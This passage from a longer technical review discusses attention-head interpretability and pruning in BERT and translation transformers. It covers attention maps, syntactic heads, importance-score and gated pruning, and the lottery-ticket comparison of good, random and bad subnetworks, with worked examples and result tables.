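Clark and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's pre-training loss. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, small changes in that attention have very little effect. This supports the idea that attending to [SEP] is a no-op, but gradients describe only small changes and can't predict what would happen if a head moved all of its attention off [SEP]. Kobayashi and colleagues later measured small contributions from special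 tokens, which is better evidence because it means an idle head can attend to these tokens and add almost nothing to its output. Researchers have since found similar "attention sinks" in many other language models.

### Five shapes of attention map

Kovaleva and colleagues approached the maps as pictures. They fine-tuned BERT-base on seven GLUE tasks, leaving out CoLA and WNLI, and noticed the same few shapes in map after map:

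| Type | Shape of the map | What the head attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | One or more columns | The same token from every position, mainly [CLS] or [SEP] |
| Diagonal | A line along the diagonal | The previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | Both | A mixture of the two |
| Block | Squares | Tokens in the same sentence, in tasks with two sentences |
| Heterogeneous | No distinct structure | Different tokens, depending on the input |

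They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a convolutional network, a standard image classifier, on them. The network reached an F1 of 0.86 on the labelled maps. They then applied it to the maps from up to 1,000 validation examples per task. The share of maps classified as heterogeneous ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP. Prasanna and colleagues later used the same five types to describe the heads of pruned BERT models.

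Kovaleva and colleagues present the heterogeneous share as an upper bound on the heads that could hold linguistic information. The heterogeneous type covers every map that does not fit one of the four simple shapes, so it can include maps that follow no linguistic relation, such as one from a head that scatters its attention at random. Kovaleva and colleagues note that the bound applies only to information beyond word order and special tokens. The heterogeneous share therefore leaves out diagonal maps, even though a diagonal map may well link many adjectives to their nouns. The bound is also an estimate, because the classifier makes mistakes.

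Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether the vertical maps reflected linguistic features, since a head that attended to "not" from every position would produce a column and could be useful for judging entailment. They measured the attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words. After fine-tuning, some heads attended more to nouns and objects (on MRPC, RTE and QQP) or to negation (on QNLI), but the amounts were negligible compared with the attention to [CLS] and [SEP].

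### Grammar or just the next word

Kovaleva and colleagues also searched for heads that link verbs to their subjects and pronouns to nouns. The candidate heads all had diagonal maps, so they may only attend to the previous or next word, which in English is often a related one.

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) measured this overlap. For each head, they divided the average attention to a set of target tokens by the average attention to all tokens. In an input of 20 tokens the average weight is 0.05, so a head that gives grammatically related tokens an average weight of 0.15 scores 3. They called a head syntactic if its mean score over 1,000 inputs was significantly above 3, and local if it passed the same test for tokens at most two positions away. On four GLUE tasks, between 42.1% and 88.8% of the syntactic heads were also local, with a mean of 70.9%. A large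 overlap is likely because the test doesn't require a head to do better than always attending to a fixed offset. The label "syntactic head" is therefore of little use without a positional baseline.

Languages with other word orders can help separate the two explanations. Kovaleva and colleagues had recommended studying verb-final languages, and Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, examined a multilingual BERT in 18 languages. In Hindi the verb comes last and the object often stands between it and the subject, so always picking the word at the best fixed offset finds only 10% of the subject links, compared with 39% in English. One head in layer 3 found 60% of these links in English and 52% in Hindi, which a head that attended only to neighboring words could not do.

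### The FrameNet test

For a test on meaning, Kovaleva and colleagues used FrameNet, a database of sentences in which annotators have marked who does what in a situation. Linguists call such a situation a frame. A selling frame, for example, has a buyer, a seller and goods. To avoid the problem of adjacent words, Kovaleva and colleagues chose 473 sentences of at most 12 tokens in which the word that evokes the frame and the marked participant were at least two tokens apart. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, the link is between "agitated" and "he".

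Each head in pre-trained BERT received a score equal to its largest attention weight on any marked link in a sentence, averaged over all the sentences. Two of the 144 heads scored 0.201 and 0.209, above the 99th percentile of all heads.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one percent of 144 heads is 1.44, so one or two heads will be above the 99th percentile whatever the test measures. The weights are also modest. Attention spread evenly over 12 tokens gives each token 0.083, but "He was becoming agitated" has only six tokens, including [CLS] and [SEP] (if BERT keeps each word whole), so each would get 0.167. Kovaleva and colleagues called the result limited evidence. *BERTering RAMS* (2020), a later experiment on news events, did find that BERT's heads can pick out the participants of an event with modest accuracy, though well above chance.

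More importantly, when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two heads one at a time in fine-tuned models, accuracy did not fall on any of the seven tasks, so none of the models depended on either head alone.

### Disabling heads with uniform attention

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by setting all of its attention weights to 1/L, where L is the number of tokens in the input. This removes the head's learned attention pattern, but the head still computes its value vectors and passes on their average. Another 2019 method, which removes heads by importance score, deletes their output entirely.

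Making a head's attention uniform is a good test of whether its pattern matters, but it can also add a new signal. In the earlier toy example, the contributions of [SEP], "cats" and "sleep" had lengths of 0.067, 0.49 and 0.09. If every weight becomes 1/3, the lengths are 0.03, 0.67 and 0.33. A head that attended mostly to [SEP] and so added little now adds an average of the whole sentence to every token. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from this new signal as well as from the loss of the old pattern. If accuracy does not drop, the model can do without the pattern and is not harmed by the new signal.

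In most cases BERT maintained its accuracy when heads were disabled, and on every task disabling some heads improved it. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 points on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head raised the score on average. Disabling all 12 heads of the first layer raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points, while disabling a layer lowered scores on QNLI and MNLI by up to 0.2 points.

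The gains are less certain than the absence of damage. The 1.2-point gain on MRPC is about five of 408 validation pairs, and it comes from the best of 144 heads. The 3.2-point gain on RTE is about nine of 277 pairs. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that a new model would have to beat the best model of the time by 1.62 points on MRPC's larger test set of 1,725 pairs to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The threshold is probably lower for comparing BERT with and without one head, since the two will agree on nearly every pair. But *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that scores on both tasks vary widely with the random seed and that some runs fail to learn at all, so another fine-tuned copy of BERT might well have had different "harmful" heads.

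Disabling heads also showed that the models for STS-B and RTE both relied on head 1 in layer 4 and head 12 in layer 2. Kovaleva and colleagues looked at the maps for these heads and saw high weights between words that occur in both input sentences. Matching words is a sensible way to judge whether two sentences are similar, and it requires no grammar. The researchers found no comparable interpretation for the heads that mattered on other tasks.

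### A relation can be visible without being used

The attention maps of the two FrameNet heads show that the heads follow a relation, but the fine-tuned models perform just as well without either head.

Redundancy is one problem, which Kadem and Zheng describe for tests that remove one head at a time. In a summary republished by TOPBOTS, the same laboratory concedes that BERT may still have important heads with meaningful patterns, and that proving it would require disabling every possible combination of heads. For 144 heads, there are 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

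The other is that the task doesn't need the relation. As support, the summary cites a BERT fine-tuned from random weights, without pre-training, described as doing "disturbingly well" on every task but STS-B. The scores in the original paper don't support that description. On MRPC, the model had 68.3% accuracy and an F1 of 81.2, the same as a model that always answers "yes". On QQP its F1 was 0, so it never correctly identified a duplicate question. It was at or near chance on RTE and QNLI. It partly learned only SST-2 (80.5%, compared with 92% after pre-training) and MNLI (61.0%, compared with 78.6%). Most of these tasks clearly require something from pre-training, though that may be knowledge of word meanings more than of grammar.

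Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested a case where the relation between verb and subject is certainly relevant. Four heads in GPT-2, an early text-generating model, attend from verbs to their subjects. Timkey and Linzen gave the model sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is" and compared the probabilities of "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. They then forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to "window".

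Their measure of subject preference is

**σ = (P − P_d) / (P_s − P_d)**

where P is the probability of "amused" in a choice between the two words, P_s is the same probability after "The woman is", and P_d is that after "The window is". A σ of 1 means that the model continues as if the woman were the subject, and 0 as if the window were. If P_s is 0.9 and P_d is 0.1, for example, a P of 0.66 gives a σ of 0.7. Over 46 usable sentences the average was 0.94 in the normal model and 0.72 with the four heads redirected. So the heads have some influence, but GPT-2 still mostly treats the right noun as the subject.

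It is unclear whether these heads matter more than others. On the word pairs, redirecting four randomly chosen heads had a larger effect than redirecting these heads in 12% of the statistical resamples, above the 5% limit Timkey and Linzen used for claiming a difference. On a second measure, which covers all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, just under the limit. They tested a single sentence structure in one small model. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports similar cases in translation models, where some heads attend strongly to a word that resolves an ambiguity, but raising or lowering that attention barely changes accuracy. It suggests redundancy as the reason.

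All of these experiments intervene on a trained model, but a pattern that a trained model can do without may have been necessary during training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, pre-trained BERT-base from scratch with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the ordinary model scored the grammatical sentence higher in 74% of the pairs in BLiMP, a test of English grammar, compared with 67% for the penalized model. The penalized model's average GLUE score was 0.69, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary model. In ordinary training, heads that follow grammatical relations appeared abruptly, shortly before BLiMP accuracy began to rise.

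This is the best evidence that the visible patterns have a function, but they are not a measure of grammatical ability. Among models that differed only in their seed, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. Rewarding such attention throughout training left the BLiMP score at 0.74 and lowered the GLUE average to 0.59. The penalty also makes it harder for BERT to use some of the most informative words in the sentence, so part of the damage may come from losing that information rather than from losing specialized heads.

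## Pruning attention heads by importance, 2019

In May 2019, two groups tested how many heads a model could lose together, which Kovaleva and colleagues couldn't determine by disabling one head or one layer at a time. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ranked the heads of trained models by a gradient-based score and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. Voita and colleagues continued training a translation model with an added penalty that favored switching heads off. Both groups removed many heads with little loss in performance, but only Voita and colleagues examined what the remaining heads attended to.

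### Deleting heads with a mask

Michel and colleagues multiply the output of each head by a mask variable ξ (the Greek letter xi), so that the attention output of a layer becomes

**MHAtt(x) = Σ ξₕ · Attₕ(x)**

where Attₕ(x) is the output of head h. A mask of 1 leaves the head as it is, and a mask of 0 deletes its output. Unlike uniform attention, this adds no new signal to the layer.

They worked with BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, and a large English-to-French translation model. The translation model has an encoder and a decoder, which produces the translation. Each has its own attention heads, and a third set of heads lets the decoder draw on the encoder's output. Each of the three sets has 16 heads in each of 6 layers, for a total of 288 heads.

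Deleting single heads had little effect. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of the 96 deletions changed the BLEU score significantly (p < 0.01), and four of those raised it. About one deletion in 96 would pass that threshold by chance.

Michel and colleagues then deleted all but the best head in a single layer. In BERT, no layer showed a significant loss, and the largest drop in accuracy was 0.96 points. The translation model depended more on multiple heads in some attention layers. Cutting its last encoder-decoder attention layer to one head lowered its BLEU score by 13.56 points, from 36.05. The BERT result applies only to cutting one layer at a time, when the other 11 layers keep all their heads and can make up for the loss.

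### The importance score

Trying every combination of heads is impossible, so Michel and colleagues needed a ranking. They defined the importance score of head h as

**Iₕ = E |∂L(x) / ∂ξₕ|**

where L(x) is the loss on text x (the error that training tries to reduce) and E is the average over many texts. The derivative measures how the loss responds to a small change in the mask. Extending that slope in a straight line from ξ = 1 to ξ = 0 gives an estimate of what deletion would do. If the derivative is −0.4, deleting the head should raise the loss by about 0.4.

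The approach comes from *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016), which used it to shrink image classifiers. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the dot product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, so one forward and one backward pass through BERT give the derivatives for all 144 heads. Measuring each deletion directly is slower because it takes 144 separate runs.

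Suppose a layer has three heads and the derivatives on four texts are as follows:

| Head | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Mean | Mean absolute value | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Head A has a large effect on every text, but it helps on two and hurts on the other two, so its mean effect is 0. Ranking heads by the plain mean would make it look useless. With absolute values, it gets the highest score, and head B is pruned first. Michel and colleagues call the absolute value "crucial" for this reason.

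Such cancellation should be common in a trained model. Multiplying a head's output by a constant has the same effect as rescaling its output matrix, which training has already adjusted to lower the loss. The mean derivative on the training data should therefore be close to zero for every head. Molchanov and colleagues make a similar argument for image classifiers and add that the derivatives still vary. If they are normally distributed around zero, their mean absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times their standard deviation. The importance score then mostly reflects how much a head's effect varies from text to text. It doesn't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones, because a head that raised the loss by 0.35 on every text would score as high as head A.

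The last column of the table shows each score divided by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer, here √(0.35² + 0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.394. Molchanov and colleagues introduced this normalization because raw scores differ in scale between layers. It also means that the final score mainly compares a head with other heads in the same layer. In a BERT layer with 12 equally important heads, each gets 0.29, however much the layer matters.

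### How many heads the models could lose

Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads from the whole model in steps of 10%, without any retraining. They report how far they could go before performance dropped noticeably:

| Model and task | Heads in total | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, English to French | 288 | 20% |
| BERT, MNLI (entailment) | 144 | 40% |
| BERT, CoLA (grammaticality) | 144 | 50% |
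| BERT, MRPC (paraphrase) | 144 | 50% |
| BERT, SST-2 (sentiment) | 144 | 60% |

The last three figures are upper estimates. Performance fell sharply beyond these points, so the models needed a substantial share of their heads. Ranking heads by the damage from deleting each one separately was slower than using the importance score and gave worse results. Michel and colleagues did not include random removal as a comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the score and how much from BERT's general redundancy.

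The important heads were partly the same on different kinds of text. When Michel and colleagues deleted heads from BERT one at a time, the effects on MNLI's two validation sets, which come from different genres, correlated above 0.5.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" also tracks a smaller German-to-English model through training. After one or two epochs (passes through the training data), the model's BLEU score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, the model kept 85–90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed. Some heads therefore become more important than others during training.

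### What the score does not measure

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) report in *Entropy Meets Importance* that the importance score is still widely used. They note as a limitation that the score depends on a head's output and the gradient at that output, but not directly on the attention weights. Two heads with very different attention maps can get similar scores if their outputs are similar. A high score is therefore not evidence that a head has a meaningful attention pattern.

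Choi and colleagues also looked at a film review that BERT misclassified after pruning. Some of the deleted heads had attended strongly to sentiment words, while some of the surviving heads attended to uninformative tokens. They conclude that the score removed the wrong heads. This example is weak evidence, since a head can give a word a large attention weight and still contribute little. Their better evidence comes from a combined score that also favors heads with concentrated attention, which improved the quality of pruned models by up to 15.2%. But they tuned the balance between the two parts of the score for each task and level of pruning, so part of the gain may come from the tuning.

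Scores can also go out of date, because deleting one head changes how much the others matter. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, use a different gradient score and recompute it after every deletion. Their BERT was 96.82% accurate before pruning and 90.08% accurate with about 20% of its heads left. Their method preserved accuracy better than removing heads at random or by how spread out each head's attention was.

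*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) returns to the direct measurement that the gradient approximates, masking each head of a large language model in turn and recording how much the loss rises. Because a few texts raise the loss very sharply, the method uses the masked model's median loss over texts. Like the 2019 score, this measures how much the model depends on a head's output but does not explain why.

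### Random gates and a price for every open head

Voita and colleagues also multiply each head's output by a number, which they call a gate, but training determines which gates close. Their main models translate English into Russian and have 8 heads in each of 6 encoder layers. They trained one model on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, a standard collection of translated text, and another on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles.

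Ideally, training would minimize the translation error plus a fixed penalty for every nonzero gate. The number of nonzero gates is called the L0 norm. Gradient-based training can't use this number directly, because it doesn't change when a gate moves from 0.6 to 0.5. It changes only when a gate reaches or leaves zero, and then it jumps.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, solved this problem for individual weights by making the gates random. Training then adjusts the probability that each gate is open, and the penalty is the sum of these probabilities, which changes smoothly. If three gates are open with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected number of open gates is 1.5. Voita and colleagues applied the same idea to whole heads and minimized

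**L(θ, φ) = L_xent(θ, φ) + λ Σ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0 | φᵢ))**

Here L_xent is the ordinary translation loss, θ stands for the model's weights, gᵢ is the gate of head i, and φᵢ holds the parameters that determine how likely the gate is to be open. The factor λ sets the penalty for an open head. If λ is 0.1, completely closing the second gate in the example reduces the penalty by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the total loss falls if the translation loss rises by less than that. A higher λ leaves fewer heads.

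The random gates must sometimes be exactly 0, or no head would ever be fully off. Louizos and colleagues therefore draw a number between 0 and 1, stretch the range slightly (for example to between −0.1 and 1.1), and set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With their example settings, a gate set midway between off and on is exactly 0 in about 23% of draws and exactly 1 in another 23%. The draws that fall in between provide a gradient that training can use to adjust the gate.

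Voita and colleagues added the gates to a fully trained model and continued training, drawing new random gate values for each batch of sentences. By the end, nearly every gate was either almost certainly open or almost certainly closed, so they could drop the randomness and use the model as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads. The gates do not depend on the input, so a head with a closed gate is removed for every sentence.

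When they pruned only the encoder, they froze the decoder so that it could not take over the work of deleted encoder heads. The remaining encoder heads could still adapt, whereas Michel and colleagues left all other heads unchanged. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) connects this difference to the different conclusions about interpretability.

### Results of gated pruning

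Voita and colleagues used gated pruning to remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads on WMT with almost no loss. On OpenSubtitles they removed all but 4 heads and lost 0.25 BLEU. The encoder has 6 layers, so at least two had no attention heads left. Subtitles are easier in one respect, since the sentences average 8 tokens, compared with 24 in the WMT data.

They also put gates on all 144 heads of the WMT model, including those in the decoder. For comparison, they trained models with the same arrangement of heads from random weights. The random baseline comes from Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, who deleted randomly chosen heads from a similar English-to-Russian model and then fine-tuned it. The table shows the change in BLEU from each group's own full model. The ranges in the last column cover three ways of dividing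 the remaining heads among the encoder, the decoder and the attention that connects them.

| Heads kept, of 144 | Gated pruning | Same arrangement, trained from scratch | Random deletion and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 to +0.04 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.61 to −0.31 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.14 to −1.05 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −2.14 to −1.26 |

When the model keeps about half of its heads, it hardly matters which ones they are, so surviving this much pruning is poor evidence that a head is important. With a quarter of the heads left, the gated model loses only about half as much as the randomly pruned ones, so the choice of heads seems to matter more. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models separately. Budhraja and colleagues also deleted half of BERT's heads at random, and after fine-tuning the model lost less than one point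 of accuracy on average over four GLUE tasks.

The models trained from scratch also did worse than the gated ones, although they had the same number of heads in the same layers. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few.

More than one set of heads may work well. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted gates to Llama 3 models, which generate text, with the weights frozen and 10 different random seeds. On grammar tasks, between 68% and 73% of heads helped in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% helped in every run. On mathematics, between 18% and 38% helped in every run. They conclude that these models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. A single run of gated pruning could therefore find one such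 set and miss the others.

### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

Before pruning, Voita and colleagues estimated each head's importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards from the model's output score and divides it among the model's parts. In each layer, a few heads were far more relevant than the rest. Voita and colleagues inspected these heads' attention maps and described three roles.

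A positional head gives its largest attention weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time, in practice always the previous or the next token. These heads also had very high confidence, with an average largest weight above 0.8, and many of them were among the most relevant.

A syntactic head finds a grammatical relation with an accuracy at least 10% higher than always choosing the most common relative position. Voita and colleagues tested subjects, objects, adjectives and adverbs. The accuracies below are for the English-to-Russian models:

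| From → to | WMT, best head | WMT, positional baseline | OpenSubtitles, best head | OpenSubtitles, positional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb → object | 78% | 41% | 61% | 46% |
| Object → verb | 73% | 41% | 84% | 46% |
| Verb → subject | 45% | 35% | 77% | 45% |
| Subject → verb | 52% | 35% | 70% | 45% |
| Adjective → noun | 82% | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Verb → adverb | 48% | 46% | 38% | 33% |

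As in BERT, the evidence is strongest for objects. The heads for subjects are much more accurate in the subtitle model than in the WMT model. Voita and colleagues suspect that this is because subtitles have a greater mix of "I", "you" and third-person subjects, which requires more attention to the link between subject and verb. About 53% of the subjects in the subtitles are first or second person, compared with 9% in the WMT data.

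The rare-word head attends to the least frequent tokens in a sentence. The paper sets no threshold for this role. In the subtitle models, one head in the first layer attended most to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%, excluding sentences made up entirely of the 500 most common tokens. In the WMT models, the corresponding head attended most to one of the two rarest tokens in more than half of sentences. Every model had such a head, and it was by far the most relevant in its layer.

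Pruning gave similar results. When the subtitle model's encoder had been pruned from 48 heads to 17, all of these roles were still present, and Voita and colleagues report that heads with identifiable roles were pruned last. This is better evidence than the attention maps alone, because the training objective rewarded only translation quality and a smaller number of heads, with no term for grammar or position.

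However, the surviving heads did not always keep their original roles. As heads were removed, some functions began to "drift", as Voita and colleagues put it, and positional heads started to follow grammatical relations as well. A syntactic head in the pruned model may have had a different role before pruning. The result also supports a broader idea of specialization than a purely grammatical one, because several of the most important heads only attend to the next or previous token. In BERT's attention maps, such heads would count as diagonal, not potentially linguistic.

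### The expectation for BERT

Michel and colleagues had shown that BERT could lose about half of its heads, but not what the remaining heads did. Voita and colleagues had found recognizable roles among the heads left after pruning, but in a translation model. Prasanna and colleagues describe how these two results led to the idea of using pruning to analyze BERT as well as to make it smaller. If BERT has many more parts than it needs, one could prune it to its most essential components, and their functions should reveal something about how the whole model works.

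## Good, random and bad subnetworks of BERT, 2020

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky tested this idea in 2020 by pruning BERT-base separately for each of the nine GLUE tasks, with five seeds per task, and comparing the surviving parts with other parts of BERT of the same size. If BERT's accuracy comes from a small set of specialized components, the surviving parts should do much better than a random selection.

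### The two pruning loops

Both loops start from a BERT fine-tuned on one task. In magnitude pruning, each step removes another 10% of the weights in the 12 layers but leaves the embeddings (the table of starting vectors for the vocabulary) intact. After each step, Prasanna and colleagues measured the score on the task's development data, labelled examples held back from training. They kept pruning while the score stayed above 90% of the full model's. On MNLI the full model scores 0.84, so pruning ends at about 0.76.

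For structured pruning, they used the importance score that Michel and colleagues had introduced for heads and extended it to MLPs. Each MLP gets a mask ν (the Greek letter nu), so that a vector z leaves the block as

**MLP_out(z) = ν · MLP(z) + z**

If ν is 0, the residual connection passes z on unchanged. Each step removes the 10% of heads and the one MLP with the lowest scores, again until the model reaches the 90% limit. The loop then tries to remove more heads alone, and after that more MLPs alone.

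Whether a head survives depends partly on what else the loop removes. Averaged over the nine tasks, about 41% of heads survive when only heads can be pruned, and 53% when MLPs are pruned too. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer MLPs has to rely more on its heads.

The 90% rule does not work on WNLI. The full model scores 0.34, far below the 0.56 that a model gets by always giving the more common answer, so removing parts of BERT can hardly make it worse. The loop deleted every MLP in all five runs. It also deleted every head in four of them, and kept all 144 in the fifth. The WNLI results are therefore useless for judging subnetworks.

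### How different the three kinds of subnetwork are

A good subnetwork consists of the parts of the model that pruning kept. A random subnetwork is the same size, with parts drawn at random from the whole model. A bad subnetwork consists of the parts that pruning removed, plus a random sample of the kept parts if there are too few removed parts to match the size of the good subnetwork.

There were often too few pruned components to make a bad subnetwork as large as the good one. On MNLI, an average of 95 heads survived and 49 did not, so a bad subnetwork with 95 heads has to contain at least 46 survivors. The table gives this overlap for four tasks, calculated from the average numbers of survivors on the assumption that all three kinds of subnetwork have the same number of heads and the same number of MLPs.

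| Task | Surviving heads, of 144 | Surviving MLPs, of 12 | Share of surviving heads also in a random subnetwork | Share also in a bad one | Share of surviving MLPs also in a random subnetwork | Share also in a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 95 | 8.4 | 66% | 48% | 70% | 57% |
| QNLI | 85 | 8.8 | 59% | 31% | 73% | 64% |
| CoLA | 92 | 10.8 | 64% | 44% | 90% | 89% |
| SST-2 | 67 | 7.8 | 47% | 0% | 65% | 46% |

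The contrast between "good" and "bad" subnetworks is therefore weaker than the names suggest. On CoLA they share nearly all their MLPs, and MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in the layers. SST-2 is the only task where pruning removed enough heads, on average, to build a bad subnetwork without reusing heads that survived pruning.

This overlap is hard to see from the published sizes. Prasanna and colleagues put the good subnetwork for MNLI at 55% of the full model, but that percentage appears to include the embeddings in the total and not in the surviving part. Measured against the layers alone, its 95 heads and 8.4 MLPs are about 69% of the weights, which leaves about 31% for the bad subnetwork rather than the 45% that the published figure suggests. Magnitude pruning removes more weights, and its good subnetwork for MNLI is 41% of the model by the published figure, or about 53% of the layers'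 weights. A bad subnetwork of that size therefore needs to take only about a tenth of its weights from the good one.

### Scores as pruned and after retraining

Prasanna and colleagues tested every subnetwork in two ways. In the "as pruned" test, they kept the fine-tuned weights of the remaining parts and ran the model without further training. This measures how much of the finished model's ability those parts carry. In the other test, they reset the remaining parts to their pre-trained weights and the task layer to its random start under the same seed, then fine-tuned the subnetwork on its own. This is the standard test for the lottery ticket hypothesis, and it measures what the parts can learn to do.

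Immediately after pruning, the three kinds of subnetwork differ clearly. With structured pruning, the scores on MNLI were 0.76 for good, 0.64 for random and 0.60 for bad subnetworks. On QNLI they were 0.83, 0.69 and 0.63. We can learn little from the good scores alone, because pruning stops when the score falls to 90% of the full model's. The other scores show that a random two thirds of BERT's heads and MLPs still works to some extent. With magnitude pruning, random subnetworks made up of half of BERT's individual weights scored only 0.33 on MNLI, which is chance level.

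Retraining removes most of the differences for structured pruning, but not for magnitude pruning:

| Task | Full model | Structured: good | Random | Bad | Magnitude: good | Random | Bad | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| QQP | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
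| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| MRPC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| RTE | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With structured pruning, random subnetworks score on average 2.5 points below good ones across these eight tasks, and bad subnetworks score 6 points below. With magnitude pruning, the gaps are 19 and 29 points. Part of this difference between the methods comes from the design of the comparison, since the structured subnetworks are larger and have much more in common with each other.

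With structured pruning, none of the subnetworks, or "tickets", quite wins in the original sense, which requires matching the full model, although the paper's title calls them all winning. The good subnetworks score four points below the full model on MNLI and six below on SST-2. In a later summary, Prasanna and colleagues wrote more carefully that BERT has no losing tickets, even if it does not fully win.

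Many of the smaller differences are within the noise. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.08 for random subnetworks on MNLI and 0.12 for bad ones on QNLI. It was 0.23 for good subnetworks on STS-B, probably because of a single failed run. Four runs at 0.85 and one at 0.34 would give the reported mean and standard deviation. Prasanna and colleagues attribute such failures to a poor match between the pruned model and the task layer's random initialization. They say the good subnetworks are the most reliable because each was selected to suit its own seed.

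Fine-tuning the bad subnetworks for six epochs instead of three didn't close the remaining gap. Their average score went from 0.682 to 0.679.

### A randomly initialized BERT and simpler models

To interpret a bad subnetwork's score of 0.80, we need to know how well a model can do without BERT's pre-training. Prasanna and colleagues therefore gave BERT random weights, pruned it at random to the size of the bad subnetworks, and fine-tuned it. They also compared the results with three of the simpler models that came with GLUE. One, CBOW, averages the vectors of the words in a sentence and so ignores their order. The other two are BiLSTMs, one with fixed word vectors (GloVe) and one with vectors from ELMo, a language model older than BERT.

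| Model | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | SST-2 | MRPC | STS-B | CoLA | Average, nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad subnetwork, structured pruning | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Random weights, same size | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Bad subnetwork, magnitude pruning | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| BiLSTM with ELMo | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
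| BiLSTM with GloVe | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| CBOW | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Most common answer | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

Two of the CoLA scores here differ from the paper's comparison, which gives 0.24 for magnitude pruning and 0.46 for CBOW. Neither of the paper's scores is consistent with the average printed beside it. The appendix gives 0.02 for magnitude pruning. For CBOW, a score of about 0.05 would give the printed average of 0.61, so 0.46 probably has a misplaced decimal point.

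The difference between the averages, 0.67 and 0.52, shows that the pre-trained weights in the bad subnetworks are useful, but the benefit varies widely by task. Pre-training adds 46 points to a bad subnetwork's score on STS-B, 17 on MNLI and three on QQP. It adds nothing on MRPC, because both models score about what they would get by always answering "yes". The MRPC result is therefore not evidence that bad subnetworks are trainable.

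On average, the bad subnetworks from structured pruning perform about as well as the BiLSTMs. Prasanna and colleagues call this a strong baseline, but it is a weak standard for a model with BERT's pre-training. The bad subnetworks score 14 points higher than the GloVe model on MNLI and 11 points lower on STS-B.

### Two other magnitude-pruning studies

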